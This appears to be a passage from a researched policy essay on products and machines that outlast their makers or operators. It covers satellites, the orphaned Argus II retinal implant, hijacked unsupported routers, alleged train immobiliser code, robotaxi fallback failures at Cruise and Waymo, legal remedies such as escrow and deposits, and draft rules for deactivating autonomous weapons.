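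Passivation is also an active mechanism that somebody usually has to order. Intelsat could not have passivated Galaxy 15 while it was ignoring commands. A timer could have given the order, but if the shutdown had been irreversible, Intelsat would have lost a satellite that it recovered in December. It is therefore better for a timer to turn off the dangerous function first, in a way that operators can undo, and shut the satellite down permanently only much later.

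### Getting out of orbit

Even a passivated satellite can collide with others. In low orbits, the thin upper atmosphere slowly drags satellites down until they burn up. This works even if every part of the satellite has failed, but it takes much longer in higher orbits. An earlier amateur satellite in almost the same orbit as AMSAT-OSCAR 7, about 1,460 kilometres up, will stay there for roughly 10,000 years. In geosynchronous orbit there is practically no drag, so operators have to move old satellites out of the way while they still respond.

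The international guideline allows satellites in low Earth orbit (up to 2,000 kilometres) at most 25 years between the end of a mission and re-entry. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites' use of radio, cut this to five years in 2022. The commission argued in its *Second Report and Order* that letting satellites take decades to come down was no longer sustainable. The Federal Register (2024) notice that put the rule into effect applies it to satellites that end their missions in low orbit, or pass through it, and re-enter without control. The commission has since replaced the entire part of its regulations that covers satellites, and in *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026) it also opened a further consultation on debris.

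In 2023, ESA adopted a five-year limit for its own missions. It also requires the chance of a collision with anything larger than a centimetre to be below one in 1,000 between the end of the mission and re-entry.

ESA's 2026 report estimates how often operators have disposed of satellites and rocket stages over about the past decade. For low orbits, the figures leave out objects that would come down in time on their own. The ranges are wide because results varied greatly from year to year.

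| Objects | Operators tried | Succeeded (25-year limit) | Succeeded (5-year limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites in low orbit | 20–85% | 5–85% | 5–65% |
| Rocket stages in low orbit | 50–95% | 45–90% | 30–80% |
| Satellites in geosynchronous orbit | 85–100% | 70–90% (no time limit) | – |

The success rate for satellites in low orbit is rising, but ESA links some of the improvement to large constellations, whose operators launch and retire many satellites of the same kind. Almost 90% of constellation satellites work in orbits low enough for drag to bring them down within the 25-year limit without any manoeuvre. Of satellites over 1,000 kilograms whose missions have ended since 2020, only 57% are due to come down within 25 years, compared with 86 to 99% of lighter ones.

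A common target is to dispose of 90% of satellites successfully. ESA says that this won't reduce the amount of debris by itself and that the rate will have to approach 100%. At 90%, 100 of every 1,000 satellites are left behind, and each can break up or be hit for as long as it stays in orbit. ESA's *SDM compliance evolution* mentions that the agency may raise its own requirement to between 93% and 95%, which would still leave 50 to 70 of every 1,000.

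Bringing satellites down moves some of the danger to the ground. About 1,200 intact objects re-entered the atmosphere in 2025. Uncontrolled ones mostly burn up, but pieces can survive. The risk to any one person is extremely low, but ESA expects total casualties to rise with the number of re-entries unless manufacturers adopt safer designs.

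## Implants and connected products after the maker leaves

Satellite operators usually want a craft to switch itself off when nobody controls it, but an implant that switches off harms the person who relies on it. More than 350 blind people received the Argus II, a retinal implant made by the Californian company Second Sight, and many were still using it when the company collapsed.

### How the Argus II works

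A small camera in a pair of glasses sends video down a wire to a processing unit on the user's belt. The unit reduces each picture to 60 points of light and dark and sends the pattern back to the glasses, which transmit it to an antenna on the outside of the eye. The antenna passes it to 60 electrodes on the retina, which stimulate the cells that still work. Users see patches of light that appear and disappear as they move their heads. Some could make out the stripes of a crosswalk, while others struggled to see basic shapes.

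The belt unit also powers the implant, according to *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a share-offering document from ClearOne, which plans to merge with Second Sight's successor. Without it, the implant can't stimulate anything. In a weapon, this dependence would be a good passive mechanism, but here it means one broken wire can leave the user blind.

Barbara Campbell's Second Sight system shut down in 2013 while she was changing trains in the New York subway. The company was still in business, but its attempts at repair didn't work. IEEE Spectrum's investigation of Second Sight, reposted by StatNano (2022), opens with her story. Her case shows how suddenly such a system can stop, but better support would not have saved it.

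### What Second Sight ended

Second Sight's Argus II cost about $150,000 in the United States and never made a profit. Foundation Fighting Blindness' *Second Sight Agrees to Merger to Maintain Retinal and Cortical Prostheses Programs* (2022) puts the implant's total revenue at under $32 million over seven years, while the company invested more than $300 million in its visual prostheses over 24 years. In July 2019 Second Sight wrote to users that it was phasing out the implant to concentrate on Orion, a similar device that stimulates the brain directly. It promised to keep a full support team and said it had secured supplies. A former engineer told Spectrum that the company "didn't really support the basic Argus after that".

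On 30 March 2020 Second Sight laid off most of its remaining employees and announced that it intended to wind down, but it did not tell its patients. Within weeks, its manufacturing equipment was up for auction. By May the staff had shrunk from more than 120 to 12.

Ross Doerr, who received his implant in 2019, was expecting a software upgrade when he learned of the layoffs by phoning his therapist. Soon afterwards he developed severe vertigo, and his doctor ordered an MRI to rule out a brain tumour. Because an MRI scanner's magnetic field can interact with the implant, hospitals had instructions to contact Second Sight first, but nobody there answered. Doerr got a CT scan instead, which found nothing but left him unsure whether he had a tumour.

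Jeroen Perk, a Dutch user who wore his system for up to nine hours a day, dropped his belt unit in November 2020 and it shattered. He asked other European users for parts and got help from one who had stopped using the device and from a doctor with a spare unit. By February 2021 he could see with the system again. The repair was possible because the broken part was outside his body and someone else no longer used theirs, but each such repair uses up parts that nobody is replacing.

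After Spectrum contacted it, the company wrote to users and clinicians to say it had a limited supply of belt units and glasses. It could not repair or replace the implants. A dead implant can stay in the eye, as Campbell's has, but it may complicate an MRI scan, and removing it requires more surgery.

### The successor

Second Sight merged with Nano Precision Medical, a developer of drug implants, in August 2022. Its chief executive had told Spectrum that he did not yet know what obligations the merged company would have to existing patients. The vision business became a subsidiary called Cortigent. In a follow-up reposted by StatNano (2023), Spectrum expected Cortigent to provide a steady but dwindling supply of replacement parts for the retinal implant, but no upgrades.

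Cortigent had 14 employees in 2023 and five, plus four consultants, by September 2026. It had no product to sell and planned to develop Orion and a device for stroke patients. It is seeking new money through a merger with ClearOne, a former maker of conferencing equipment that sold nearly all its operating assets in 2025. The deal requires ClearOne to raise at least $10 million and stay listed on Nasdaq. On 8 October 2026, Nasdaq's staff decided to delist ClearOne, according to secwatch.observer's *ClearOne gets Nasdaq delisting notice after missing $2.5M stockholders' equity rule* (2026). ClearOne said it would request a hearing, which would suspend the decision.

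The legal successor to the Argus II's maker has little money and no commercial reason to spend it on a discontinued product. ClearOne notes that many patients have used their implants for more than ten years and presents this as proof of good manufacturing. It probably is, but longer-lasting implants also leave patients without normal support for longer. Doerr had less than a year of normal support for a device that might work for a decade.

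The six people who tested Orion, a device on the surface of the brain, faced the same uncertainty. Benjamin Spencer, one of them, told Spectrum that all six had considered having it removed while the operation was still funded. Four eventually had it removed. ClearOne attributes the three removals during the study to reasons unrelated to the device's safety or efficacy, and one patient needed an MRI scan. That doesn't rule out worry about support as a reason for the others.

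### A hub switched off and routers left on

The Revolv hub was a $299 box that let people control their lights, locks and thermostats from one app. It depended on a cloud service, and its maker sold it with a "lifetime subscription", according to perzanow.ski's *FTC's Revolv investigation*. Nest, a maker of connected thermostats, bought the company in October 2014 and stopped selling the hub. In February 2016, Nest announced that the hub would stop working after 15 May. It told Fortune (2016) that users had received 75 days' notice and that it would consider compensation case by case. After a user's angry post drew attention to the shutdown, Nest offered full refunds.

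The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, investigated, and its staff wrote in the closing letter (FTC, 2016) that reasonable buyers would not expect Nest to make their hubs unusable, and that doing so could cause buyers substantial injury they could not avoid. The agency took no action, partly because a limited number of hubs had been sold and Nest was paying refunds. It added that this decision did not mean Nest had obeyed the law.

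A refund is a fair remedy for a hub, since the owner can buy another and use the wall switch in the meantime. A refund would be nearly useless to Perk, because no other company could sell him a belt unit that worked with the implant in his eye.

One advantage of Nest's decision was that a hub that no longer works can't be used against anyone else. Old internet routers usually keep working after the maker stops updating them, and their owners may not notice that anything has changed. In May 2025 the FBI warned that criminals were taking over unsupported routers, including Linksys models such as the E1200. They used TheMoon, malware that security researchers had known about since 2014 and that doesn't need the router's password. The criminals then sold access through two services, Anyproxy and 5socks, which made a buyer's traffic appear to come from an ordinary home.

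US prosecutors charged four men that month and said the services had offered more than 7,000 such connections and earned over $46 million. The router's owner still had a working internet connection. Most of the harm fell on the victims of what buyers did with the connections they bought, who had never dealt with Linksys and could not demand a refund or an update.

Makers could program routers to keep carrying traffic when support ends but turn off remote administration, a feature that lets somebody change the settings over the internet. The FBI said that the hijacked routers had this feature turned on, and it advised owners who could not replace a router to disable the feature. Few households need it, and turning it off would close an easy way in for attackers. Other flaws would remain, so this would only reduce the risk. It would still be better than switching off every router on the day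 its support ends, which would prevent the hijackings but also cut off households that use the connection for emergency calls or medical alarms.

### Who holds the switch

Nest told its customers that it would switch off their hubs, but a train manufacturer in Poland is accused of building a shutdown mechanism into its trains without telling the owners.

The regional operator Koleje Dolnośląskie hired an independent workshop, SPS, to overhaul its Impuls trains, which the Polish company Newag had built. In 2022 trains would not start after SPS had serviced them, although its mechanics could find nothing wrong. SPS hired three members of Dragon Sector, a Polish group of security researchers, to examine the software. In December 2023 they publicly described code that immobilised trains. They said it acted when a train had stood still for many days and, in one version, when the train's satellite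 position was inside a competitor's workshop. They found similar code in other operators' trains.

One condition, according to the researchers, made the computer report a compressor fault if the day was at least 21, the month at least 11 and the year at least 2021. Whoever wrote it probably meant "from 21 November 2021 onwards", but because the code compared the three numbers separately, it applied only from the 21st to the end of November and December. The train was out of service on those days in 2021, so the fault appeared a year later.

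Newag denies adding code to make trains fail. It has called the accusations slander by a competitor, said that it does not know who has interfered with the software, and argued that hacking trains endangers railway safety. The researchers say that they read the software but did not change it. Newag sued them and SPS, alleging copyright infringement and unfair competition, and Polish prosecutors opened an investigation into the immobilised trains. When the researchers spoke publicly again in December 2024, no court had decided which account was right.

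Tampering by one workshop would not easily explain why several operators' trains contain similar code, which supports the researchers' account of where the code came from. It does not establish who ordered the code or why.

The alleged conditions resemble safeguards. A designer might choose to make an abandoned tractor stop in a certain place, after a certain date or after a long time without use. Whether such a rule is a safeguard depends on whether the owner knows the conditions, whether the machine displays the true reason for stopping, and who can restart it. A party that can restart the machine and also earns money from repairs has a reason to make it stop too often. The rule would be harder to abuse if the purchase contract stated the conditions and an independent body could also lift them.

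### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which became law in December 2024, sets security rules for products with software or a data connection. Manufacturers must declare a support period during which they will deal with security flaws. The period must be at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. When setting it, manufacturers must consider how long people will reasonably expect to use the product, and the act's introductory text mentions routers and industrial equipment as products that often last longer than five years. Buyers must be able to see the month and year in which support ends. Each security update must remain available for at least ten years after its release, or until the support period ends if that is later.

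The act makes only minimal provision for a maker that disappears. A manufacturer that is about to cease operations, and so can no longer comply, must inform the authorities beforehand and, as far as possible, its users. Such notice would have helped Doerr. But the act doesn't require anyone to take over the work, and its fines, which can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, do little to deter a company with no assets left.

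Under the timetable adopted in 2024, manufacturers must report actively exploited flaws from 11 September 2026, and most other duties apply from 11 December 2027. The reporting duty also covers older products, but the support period applies to them only if someone substantially modifies them after the 2027 date, so the act will not bring updates to the routers on the FBI's list. The act does not cover medical devices, cars, certified aircraft equipment or marine equipment, which have their own EU laws, so the Argus II would be exempt. It also excludes products made only for defence or national security.

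A pump controller sold in January 2028 with the legal minimum of five years' support will go unsupported for 25 years if the pump runs for 30. A longer legal minimum would help, but a 30-year promise depends on the company keeping it. Neato's parent company promised five years of service for Neato's vacuum cleaners and provided about two.

### Three remedies

In escrow, a maker deposits its source code, tools and documents with an independent agent, who releases them if the maker closes or ends support. This could keep some products usable after their maker leaves. When the American company Autonomic Technologies closed in 2019, more than 700 people had its implant for cluster headaches. Nature reported in 2022 that they and their doctors had lost access to the software needed to adjust it.

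The deposit has to include the signing keys, the secret numbers used to prove to a device that an update is genuine. Without them, a new maintainer may write a repair that no device will accept. But a thief who got the keys could send a harmful update to every unit, so the escrow agent becomes a possible source of common-cause failure. The agent should build the software from the deposit every year or so, because an incomplete copy may look complete until somebody needs it.

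Escrow could easily have helped Doerr, whose hospital needed only the instructions for scanning a person with the implant, which did not need to be secret. It would not have fixed Perk's belt unit, at least not quickly, because a volunteer with the plans could not lawfully have sold a substitute right away. The FDA, the US medical regulator, had to approve modifications to the external parts of the Argus II, and approving one set took from November 2019 to February 2021.

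Releasing the source code to everyone avoids the need to choose a successor. The Cyber Resilience Act encourages, but doesn't require, manufacturers to consider releasing the code when support ends or sharing it with a company that will continue the work. Public release works best when the users include capable programmers. Embodied, the maker of the Moxie robot, issued a final update that let owners connect their robots to their own servers, but a parent without technical skills would still have needed help.

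Published code also helps attackers find flaws, and owners of old routers are the least likely to install a volunteer's repair. Volunteer support also ends eventually. OpenWrt, a free operating system for routers, has dropped models with too little memory for its newer versions. A product that could endanger strangers therefore needs a way to shut down or disable its dangerous functions, even if its code is published.

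Unlike the other two remedies, a fund or a successor with a duty to maintain the product would provide for paying somebody to do the work. But a small company could raise little this way. If Second Sight had set aside 5% of its Argus II revenue, it would have saved at most $1.6 million, or about $4,600 for each user. Spread over 20 years, that is $80,000 a year, barely enough for one engineer, with nothing left for spare parts. A fund shared by all implant makers could do better, because only some of them will fail, but the sound companies would probably resist paying for the weak ones.

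Regulators could instead require anyone who buys a failed company's technology to support its existing users. Cortigent's history suggests that the duty would have to be specific, such as supplying a set number of spare belt units and running a telephone line for hospitals, because a general promise of support has already failed these patients once. If the duty is too expensive, nobody will buy the technology, and users will be left with the escrow deposit. Some of the work can continue without a company. Gislin Dagnelie of Johns Hopkins University set up a network of clinicians who still work with Argus II patients.

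None of these arrangements can repair electronics inside an eye. Designers can make these arrangements more useful by putting the parts most likely to break or become outdated outside the body, where users can replace them without surgery. Perk, for example, got his artificial vision back because the part he broke was on his belt.

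## Self-driving vehicles without a responsible company

Jeroen Perk waited about three months for his artificial vision to work again, but a self-driving car that loses a sensor in traffic must respond on its own within seconds. Carmakers plan for this in detail, but their plans usually end with company staff coming to help.

### How a car gives up on a trip

The hardware and software that drive the car form its automated driving system. The system is designed to work only under certain conditions, such as particular streets, speeds and kinds of weather, which engineers call its "operational design domain". If it detects a fault or leaves this domain, it should perform a "fallback" that ends in a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that makes a crash less likely. These terms come from J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE International that also sorts driving systems into levels.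 A level 3 system can ask a person in the car to take over, but a level 4 system has to reach the minimal risk condition by itself.

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour when its forward lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, fails. The system detects that the data have stopped or no longer agree with the radar and cameras. It checks whether the remaining sensors are good enough for this road, speed and weather. If they aren't, the car slows down, uses those sensors to find a place to stop, and stops there. It applies the parking brake, turns on its hazard lights and alerts the company, which sends someone to collect it.

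Choosing where to stop is the difficult part. The car could brake gently and stop in about seven seconds and 50 metres, but it would be in a traffic lane. If the nearest parking space is 300 metres away and the car goes there at 20 kilometres an hour, it drives for almost a minute without one of its main sensors.

Regulators have left open where the car should stop. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records proposed guidance for new United Nations rules, under which a car could stop in its lane, on the shoulder, beyond the next motorway exit or in the nearest parking space. The UN texts call the result a "mitigated" risk condition, which is more accurate than "minimal" because a car stopped in a lane has rarely reached the lowest available risk. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith wants a stricter definition. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he writes that a system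 arguably belongs in level 3 if it simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not.

The fallback is an active mechanism, because the sensors, computer, steering and brakes must all work well enough to complete it. Makers therefore add backup computers and brakes, but a backup brake doesn't help if the software chooses the wrong manoeuvre.

### A pull-over with a woman under the car

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car. The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It braked but hit her too, then stopped.

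The car then started moving again. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software had classified the collision as a side impact. It was programmed to respond by pulling over, so the car drove on for about six metres and dragged the woman with it. She survived with serious injuries. Later that month California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and officials accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay where they were after such a collision.

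Pulling over is sensible after a minor collision, because a car left in a lane can cause a second crash, but the car should stay put when a person may be underneath it. To distinguish between these situations, the car relied on the same system that had just misclassified the collision, so one mistake could make both the driving and the fallback fail. Staying stopped after every collision would have prevented the dragging, but would leave many more cars standing in traffic.

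### A fleet waiting for answers

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But when its software is uncertain, a car sometimes requests a remote employee's confirmation that it can go, and waits for the answer.

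From about 5 p.m., requests arrived much faster than usual and the answers took longer. Some cars stood at intersections while they waited for answers. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and sent cars to park or return to their depots.

In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, almost two per car. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. After the rest, staff or others had to retrieve it manually. San Francisco's transportation authority, SFCTA, counted at least 63 manual retrievals, which is consistent with Waymo's figures. SFCTA also stated that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that is more than the 829 cars Waymo reported, so SFCTA probably counted stops as cars. Waymo also notes that some stops had ordinary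 causes, such as congestion, so the total overstates the effect of the dark signals.

Even a few badly placed cars can do harm. SFCTA reports that at least three cars hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. Waymo's representative spoke only of a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

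A small staff shortage can cause long waits. If employees can answer 20 requests a minute and 25 arrive, 150 cars are waiting after half an hour, and the newest will wait more than seven minutes. Waymo told US Senator Edward Markey in a February 2026 letter that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. Smith suspects that companies in this industry manage such queues poorly, and notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. He adds that if the power cut had also taken down all wireless communication, the cars could not have received any help.

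A safeguard caused these jams. Waiting for a human is reasonable when one car can't resolve a situation, just as shutting down was reasonable for one generator on the 787. But when hundreds of cars meet the same problem at once, the waiting cars block the city's streets.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. Both measures probably help, but they rely on the company to monitor its cars. If Waymo closed and its cars somehow kept running, every request would go unanswered. The cars would need a limit on how long they wait before pulling over or driving somewhere they could stay without blocking anyone.

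### What the law asks of the company

Cruise's closure was orderly. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, and the company could keep the cars off the road because it owned them. A robotaxi that depends on its company for trips, charging and remote help is already under something close to a lease. A privately owned self-driving car is a harder case because its owner may want to keep using it after the company is gone.

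Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a company to be responsible for how each authorised car drives itself. This "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, must be of good repute and good financial standing and able to meet its obligations. The act also requires a licensed operator to oversee the car on journeys where nobody on board is ready to drive. The government planned to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

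If the company no longer meets the requirements, ministers can suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The person in the driving seat then has to drive the car like any other, and loses the act's protection from prosecution for what the car does while driving itself. A car with no controls for a human can't lawfully be used, because the act makes it an offence to use a vehicle with neither a driver nor licensed oversight. On paper, this is safe degradation for cars with human controls, since they lose self-driving but a person can still drive them.

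But withdrawing an authorisation changes only the car's legal status. If the company has no staff left, there may be nobody to send the command that turns the feature off, and an owner could keep using it illegally. The act doesn't require anyone to take over the care of an insolvent company's cars or to set money aside for it, though ministers could deal with some of this in regulations.

People injured by such a car are better protected. Under an earlier British law, from 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. With the company bankrupt, the insurer would probably bear the loss, so it would have good reason to charge more or refuse cover once the software no longer received updates. Since drivers must have motor insurance, the annual renewal could work as a lease, and the insurer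 deciding whether to renew would lose money by being careless.

The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles put the main duties on the manufacturer. It must document that the driving system will be free of unreasonable safety risks throughout its lifetime, and must run a safety management system. As adopted, the rules had no procedure for a manufacturer's insolvency. General EU vehicle law ends a type's approval when production stops permanently, which prevents the sale of new cars but leaves existing ones on the road. If a car lasted 15 years but its manufacturer closed after five, the company bound by the lifetime duty would not exist for the remaining ten. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't fill this gap because it exempts cars.

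In June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted Regulation 185, which covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated late July at the earliest, gives countries six months to object, so the regulation was not yet binding in early December. The regulation requires manufacturers to have audited safety management systems for the driving system's full life cycle and to monitor and report how their vehicles perform on the road, according to UN News (2026).

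Ageing did come up during the drafting. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists a proposal on the vehicle life cycle that Canada, the European Commission, Japan and the United Kingdom submitted in October 2025. A manufacturer required to plan for its vehicles' last years may leave useful instructions, but it cannot monitor anything after it has dismissed its staff. A life-cycle duty does not by itself ensure that anyone takes over the manufacturer's responsibilities.

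SAE found a different gap in the draft, which matters even while the company exists. In its comment, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE noted that manufacturers would have to report a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not a stop in an unsafe place or a conflict on the way to the stop. Waymo and Cruise had roughly these unreported problems in San Francisco. A regulator that receives only reports of failed stops could wrongly conclude that a fleet was degrading safely.

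### What Fisker's owners lost and got back

No company has yet abandoned a large number of privately owned driverless cars, so the closest evidence comes from a car that people drive themselves. Fisker, a Californian company, sold an electric SUV called the Ocean, which relied on the company's servers for its phone app and software updates. After Fisker filed for bankruptcy in June 2024, owners had no working warranty or reliable supply of parts, and their cars' software still had known faults.

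Fisker owners also faced safety recalls. US law requires a manufacturer to repair recalled cars for free, but Fisker at first told owners that they would have to pay for the labour, and only later reversed this. The episode shows how little a legal duty protects owners when the company that owes it has no money and many other creditors.

American Lease, a New York firm that rents cars to ride-hail drivers, agreed to buy more than 3,000 unsold Fisker Oceans for about $46 million. In October 2024 it told the bankruptcy court that Fisker had only just disclosed that the cars' data could not be moved to a server outside Fisker's control. American Lease could not fully run the cars without Fisker's servers, and it eventually negotiated access to the software and online services it needed.

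Private owners each had less bargaining power, so thousands of them formed an association. Members studied the software, found parts and helped one another with repairs. They recovered a lot, but it took months of unpaid work and unusual skills. Having the software and its signing keys in escrow would have made this easier.

Throughout all this, most Oceans could still take their owners to work, because a person was driving. An automated driving system also needs somebody to correct its maps, respond to its requests for help and change its behaviour when the roads change. The owners' association, a group of volunteers, would have struggled to take on that role, because under the British act it would have had to show good financial standing and the ability to take responsibility for every car.

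### Pythons in the Everglades

If nobody takes responsibility for a machine, the public may have to find and remove it. *Python Hunting* (Stone and Stone, 2026) proposes learning from Florida's fight against the Burmese python. Pet owners and breeders probably released the first snakes into the Everglades, where they multiplied and devastated the native mammals. The state had nobody to sue, and it now pays selected hunters by the hour, plus $50 for a python longer than four feet, more for each extra foot, and $200 for clearing an active nest.

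Kerri Lynn Stone, a law professor in Florida, and Joshua Stone, an attorney, expect similar trouble from machines that outlast their owners. They imagine a driverless taxi that pays for its own charging from fares and keeps driving indefinitely. They concede that abandoned AI does not yet pose a noticeable risk, but argue that Florida's mistake with pet snakes was to wait. Nobody had tagged or sterilised the snakes, and there was no fund for catching those that escaped.

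Under their proposal, each risky machine would have a licence and a tag identifying it and its owner, much like a number plate. The owner would pay a fee based on how hard the machine would be to find and remove, and would get some or all of it back for disposing of the machine properly. Otherwise, the money would go to whoever captured the machine. The proposal also includes bonds or insurance to pay for damage, criminal penalties for releasing dangerous machines, kill switches, and materials that degrade so that a machine eventually stops by itself.

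A machine would count as abandoned if its last registered owner disclaimed it or could no longer show control over it. A regulator could test control by having the owner send the machine an instruction, which it would have to carry out within a set time. The test might be yearly for a harmless machine and continuous for a dangerous one. This scheme resembles a lease, except that a missed renewal sends out a hunter instead of stopping the machine, so it could work even if the machine's shutdown mechanism had failed.

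The advance payment is the best part of the proposal. The small sums that Second Sight could have saved for its patients suggest that maintaining an orphaned product is expensive, but towing a car away is cheap. A deposit of $1,000 on each of the 829 Waymo cars in the blackout would have raised $829,000, and if an independent body held the money, it would still be there after the company failed. The refund also gives owners a reason to hand in old machines, whereas a plain bounty could tempt people to release machines to collect it.

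The comparison with snakes is weaker in other respects. Pythons breed, so their numbers may grow even if hunters catch thousands, but each car removed after the factory has closed permanently reduces the number left. Stone and Stone speculate that robots may one day reproduce, but the case for tags and deposits doesn't depend on this. They acknowledge that machines are the harder problem in one way, since a machine may last for decades while a python dies after some years.

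Snakes also behave independently, whereas cars with the same software can all go wrong at the same time. Removing them one by one, as hunters do with pythons, would then be far too slow. A shared stop command would be faster, but an attacker could use it too, and a fleet that obeyed it instantly would leave cars standing in traffic lanes. Unlike a dead python, a disabled car may still cause harm, for example by blocking an ambulance on a bridge, so whoever disables it must also be able to move it.

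A car is also usually worth something to someone. It may secure a loan or belong to a bankrupt company's creditors, so a hunter can't simply destroy it. Property law often deals with ownerless things by giving them a new owner. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) describes how it can reassign abandoned property that nobody can trace to its original owner, though he thinks autonomous AI complicates these rules. A new owner would solve most of the problem for an ordinary car, but a self-driving car's software would still go unmaintained if the new owner lacked the means to maintain it.

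The definition of abandonment has the same weakness. It depends on the owner's control, so it would cover the roaming taxi but not a privately owned car whose maker has gone. That car would pass the test if it drove around the block when its owner told it to. The Cruise car would probably have passed on the morning of the accident. To find out whether an old car still drives safely, an inspector would have to test how it responds to roadworks, unlit traffic signals and people on the ground. The inspector would need test equipment and data that may have disappeared with the maker.

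## Autonomous weapons and the draft duty to deactivate

Unlike a neglected self-driving car, which is dangerous when something goes wrong, an abandoned autonomous weapon can kill while working as its makers intended. Governments have discussed such weapons in Geneva for more than ten years, under the convention that produced the 1996 limits on landmines. Their draft includes a measure to deactivate the weapons, but it is much looser than the rule for mines.

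The discussions take place in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. The GGE's *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 describes such a weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening. A weapon still fits this description if a soldier has set the type of target beforehand.

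On 4 September 2026, hours before the group adopted its final report, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said that the description depends on what a weapon can do, not on its purpose. According to a United Nations transcript, he also distinguished between a particular formation that soldiers have selected and a category of targets from which the weapon selects. A missile that can attack only the selected formation would apparently fall outside the description, while a weapon that attacks any tank it finds falls within it. A drone that soldiers usually steer by hand also falls within it if the drone can attack on its own. This approach suits the problem of abandoned weapons, because a weapon can still attack on its own after the soldiers who usually controlled it have left.

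### How a weapon outlasts its mission

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area and dives at a target when it finds one. If it finds none, its battery or fuel eventually runs out and it comes down. This passively limits the search, but the warhead may survive the landing and become unexploded ordnance. A fuze that arms only in the final dive should leave a less dangerous wreck than one that arms soon after launch, but the wreck could still explode, as unarmed M85 bomblets did in a cement mixer.

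Some mines use sensors to trigger their explosion. Russia's POM-3, an anti-personnel mine found in Ukraine in 2022, detects footsteps through the ground with a seismic sensor and has a self-destruct timer. Having a timer does not show that it works reliably, as the field counts of M85 duds demonstrated. A better sensor would not remove the danger either, because even one that could reliably tell a person from a cow could not tell a soldier's footsteps from those of a farmer who has come home after the war.

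An unattended sentry gun could last the longest. With mains electricity or a solar panel, it doesn't run out of energy, and it stays dangerous until it has fired all its ammunition. The difference can be measured in weapon-hours, adapted from mine-years. A loitering munition that searches for an hour adds one weapon-hour, while a sentry gun that stays on for 30 years adds about 263,000.

A target can also change while the weapon stays the same. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) therefore proposes restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. This restriction would remain useful longer than most because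 a tank has no civilian use to return to, but it would not protect children who climb on a wrecked tank ten years later.

### What the December draft said about time

The draft says that countries "should" keep autonomous weapons under human judgement and control, and lists measures for doing so. One is to limit what types of targets a weapon can attack by itself, for how long, over what area and how many times. Another is to keep it within a defined perimeter. The draft gives no figures for any of these limits.

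The draft also doesn't specify what enforces these limits. If a commander's orders limit a sentry gun to 48 hours, somebody has to return and switch it off. A timer in the gun can enforce the limit even after the unit has fled. A limit on the number of attacks can be passive, because a gun loaded with ten rounds can fire only ten. Norway suggested requiring some kind of new authorisation after a set number of attacks, which would be a lease counted in attacks instead of days.

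Under another measure, the weapon must not be able to "significantly" change its mission parameters, such as its targets and operating area, without human intervention. This includes changes made by learning during the mission. The measure keeps an old weapon doing what its commander ordered, even if the order is out of date. But the weapon can still exceed its limits without changing any parameter. If its clock stops, a 48-hour mission never ends, and if someone falsifies its satellite navigation, it may attack outside its perimeter while calculating that it is inside.

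The draft's strongest limit on how long an autonomous weapon can stay on may be a prohibition that doesn't mention time. Countries may not use such a weapon if they cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law of war requires. Nobody could anticipate what a sentry gun will shoot at over 30 years, so deliberately leaving one on for that long would be hard to defend. But the prohibition applies to the decision to use the weapon, so it may not cover a commander who reasonably expects to collect the gun within days and then loses the position.

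The draft's provisions on reviews and testing have a similar gap. They call for a new legal review when somebody significantly modifies a weapon's targeting functions or expected effects. A weapon left untouched in a warehouse would not trigger a review, even though its detonator and battery change as they age. The provisions also call for realistic simulations in testing, but a simulation is unlikely to reveal a fault like the crushed slot that jammed both fuzes of the M85.

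### A stop command that may not arrive

The December draft covers deactivation in one clause. Countries should ensure that autonomous weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate" a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation. Because of the "and/or", a weapon that can be deactivated by radio appears to comply even without a built-in mechanism.

A radio command needs someone who decides to send it, a transmitter with the right codes, a clear signal, a working receiver and software that carries it out. If each of these works 95% of the time, independently of the others, the command succeeds about 77% of the time and leaves, on average, 226 of 1,000 weapons active. But weapons in the same area share the sender, the transmitter and often the signal conditions, so a common-cause failure, such as radio jamming or the defeat of the army that holds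 the codes, could leave all 1,000 active.

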